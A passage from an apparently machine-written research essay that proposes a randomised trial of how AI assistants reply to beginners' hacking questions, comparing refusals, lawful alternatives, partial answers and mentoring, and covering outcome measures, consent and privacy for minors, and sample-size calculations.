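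Research on suicide prevention has a similar gap. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that many studies count a chatbot's response as a success if it gives a crisis line's details, but that none has examined whether young people use them. It cites interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though the chatbots had referred them to one. Beginners might likewise ignore an assistant's link to a hacking practice site.

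### The closest trial so far

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people who ask security questions to different styles of reply and tracked what they did next. The best template for one is a study of rude comments on Reddit. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people whose comments moderators had removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. The 893 people who agreed were randomly assigned to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation.

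In the first round of the trial, 12% of conversations included some self-reflection and 29% included hostility. The researchers then made the chatbots more casual and less focused on the removed comment, and in the second round 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and 11% included hostility. But the invitation had also changed, and only 9% of people accepted the new one, compared with 20% before, so the second round may have attracted people who were easier to talk to.

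Foote and colleagues compared participants' comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. None of the chatbots significantly reduced toxic behaviour compared with the control group. People who had been more hostile in the past were less likely to have a good conversation, which suggests that the conversations went best with the people who needed them least. The median conversation had only three messages from each side, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a longer programme with a current model might do better. Even so, a pupil may thank an assistant for its advice about permission and then test the school's website without it.

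Other studies of safety messages are less useful as templates. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings in real chatbot conversations, but with only 45 users, and the warnings were about the chatbot's faults, such as overconfidence and flattery. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page reports that one warning from reThink, the chatbot on Pornhub, deterred users from continuing their illegal searches in 82% of sessions. There was no comparison group without the warning, so it is impossible to tell how many users would have stopped after one search anyway.

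### A trial of reply styles

A trial for hacking questions could recruit beginners through practice platforms, computing clubs and social media, and give them an assistant to use for three months. It would need requests with several defensible replies, such as request C. Request B would be unsuitable because the assistant should refuse it in every group.

Researchers could split participants into four groups, which would receive a flat refusal, a refusal with a lawful alternative, a partial answer with a question about permission, or mentoring that continues across sessions. To keep the replies consistent, the researchers could copy Zheng and colleagues, who gave a model a definition and examples of each style and had it write every version.

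An assistant should do more than link to a lawful alternative. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a tool that offers crisis services, asks what is stopping the person from using them and responds to those concerns. An assistant could do the same when it suggests a practice site. If a teenager says the exercises look too hard, for instance, the assistant could suggest an easier one.

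Each person in a trial should get the same style of reply throughout. If the assistant chose a style at random for every message, someone it refused could ask again until it answered. Classmates might also show each other their replies, so a trial in schools should assign each class or school a single style. This design is called a cluster randomised trial, and *Can a police-delivered intervention improve children's online safety?* (Alderman, Ariel and Harinam, 2023) used it to test a police programme in Australian schools. It usually needs more participants than assigning pupils individually, because pupils in the same class tend to behave alike.

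| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Whether the person asks the assistant another security question within four weeks | Someone who stays away may be learning elsewhere |
| Uptake of legal practice | Exercises completed on a partner platform, using a personal code | People may practise on platforms the researchers can't see |
| Later requests | Reviewers who don't know the person's group judge whether requests target real systems without permission | People may learn to hide the target |
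| Self-reports | Surveys after one, six and twelve months about criminal forums and unauthorised access | People may lie or drop out |

Of these outcomes, only self-reports could reveal d, by showing whether more people joined criminal communities after refusals than after partial answers. Following up with young people in this way is feasible. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues (2023) studied whether children and young adults sought further help after using a German chat service for people in crisis.

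Completed exercises are a better measure of uptake than clicks, but few users are likely to complete any. Scanlan and colleagues found that very few people took up the reThink chatbot's offer of help, though a practice site may appeal more than a helpline.

The researchers should ask participants about past behaviour before the trial begins and publish their analysis plan in advance. They should also analyse all participants in their assigned groups, even those who stop using the assistant. Otherwise, if the most annoyed people in the refusal group left, the refusals would look less harmful than they were. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong need for definite answers gave harsher judgments of AI systems that refused. A short questionnaire at the start could measure this need and help show whether those people are also more likely to go elsewhere.

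### Consent and privacy for minors

Participants should consent before the researchers assign them to a group, as in the Reddit trial. If people knew their group first, those assigned to flat refusals might decline to take part, and the groups would no longer be comparable. On the consent form, the researchers can explain that the assistant's replies will vary without revealing which reply they expect to work best.

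People who are told that researchers will read their questions may ask fewer risky ones. A company could avoid this problem by varying its replies to ordinary users without telling them, but it would be hard to justify secretly following teenagers to see which of them commit crimes.

The trial could start with adults aged 18 to 24 and extend to teenagers if an independent committee finds no sign of harm. That would delay evidence about teenagers, the age group that matters most. People under 18 have taken part in studies of sensitive subjects before. *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention* describes a pilot study of online suicide-prevention messages with 189 Australians aged 16 to 25, recruited through social media adverts. Participants reported improvements, but the pilot had no control group, so the researchers planned a randomised trial.

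Rules on minors' consent and data differ between countries. For participants under 16, the researchers would probably want both a parent's permission and the teenager's agreement. Requiring a parent's permission may exclude teenagers who keep their interest in hacking secret, who may be the ones most at risk. Parents who give permission should not see the conversations or survey answers, or their children will have good reason to lie.

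Participants who report unauthorised access may be admitting to a crime, so surveys should ask how often it happened without asking for names, dates or targets. Researchers should store the answers separately from participants' identities, but they should not promise complete secrecy, because a court might demand the records. The consent form should explain what would happen if someone revealed a plan to cause serious harm. When the study ends, all participants should receive the lawful alternatives, including those who had received flat refusals.

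### Why convictions are a poor outcome

Convictions seem more objective than surveys, but they are too rare to be useful here. Suppose that 1.14% of one group would become persistent computer offenders, the rate British teenagers reported in the Millennium Cohort Study, and that a better style of reply would halve this to 0.57%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

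n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.0114 and p₂ is 0.0057, which gives about 4,100 people per group. In the Reddit trial, about 12% of the people invited agreed to take part. At that rate, the researchers would have to invite about 68,000 people to fill just two groups.

That calculation assumes the researchers learn about every offender. If only one in 20 were convicted, about two people would be convicted in a group of 4,100 without the better replies, and about one in a group with them. The trial would then need about 83,000 people per group. The National Crime Agency acknowledges that the authorities may detect and prosecute computer offences less often than common crimes, and its study found too few new offences to analyse why people had reoffended.

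Convictions can also come years after an offence, and they depend on how thoroughly the police investigate. If one style of reply made offenders better at hiding, convictions would fall while the damage stayed the same. To match participants with police records, the researchers would need names and dates of birth, which would make people less willing to admit offences in the surveys.

Convictions are a more practical outcome measure when many participants are likely to reoffend. In *Examining the effectiveness of Gateway*, Cochrane, Booth and colleagues (2021) planned a randomised trial of an alternative to court intended to reduce reoffending among young adults who had committed minor offences. Most beginners who ask an assistant about hacking have committed no offence.

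It would be much easier to measure whether refusals send people to criminal communities than whether they increase offending. If 1% of people who received partial answers joined such a community, compared with 3% of those who were refused, a trial could detect the difference with about 770 people per group. But with the model's invented value for k, that difference would add only one offender per 1,000 people. Detecting that increase in offending, from 1.14% to 1.24%, would take about 185,000 people per group, even if every offender admitted it.
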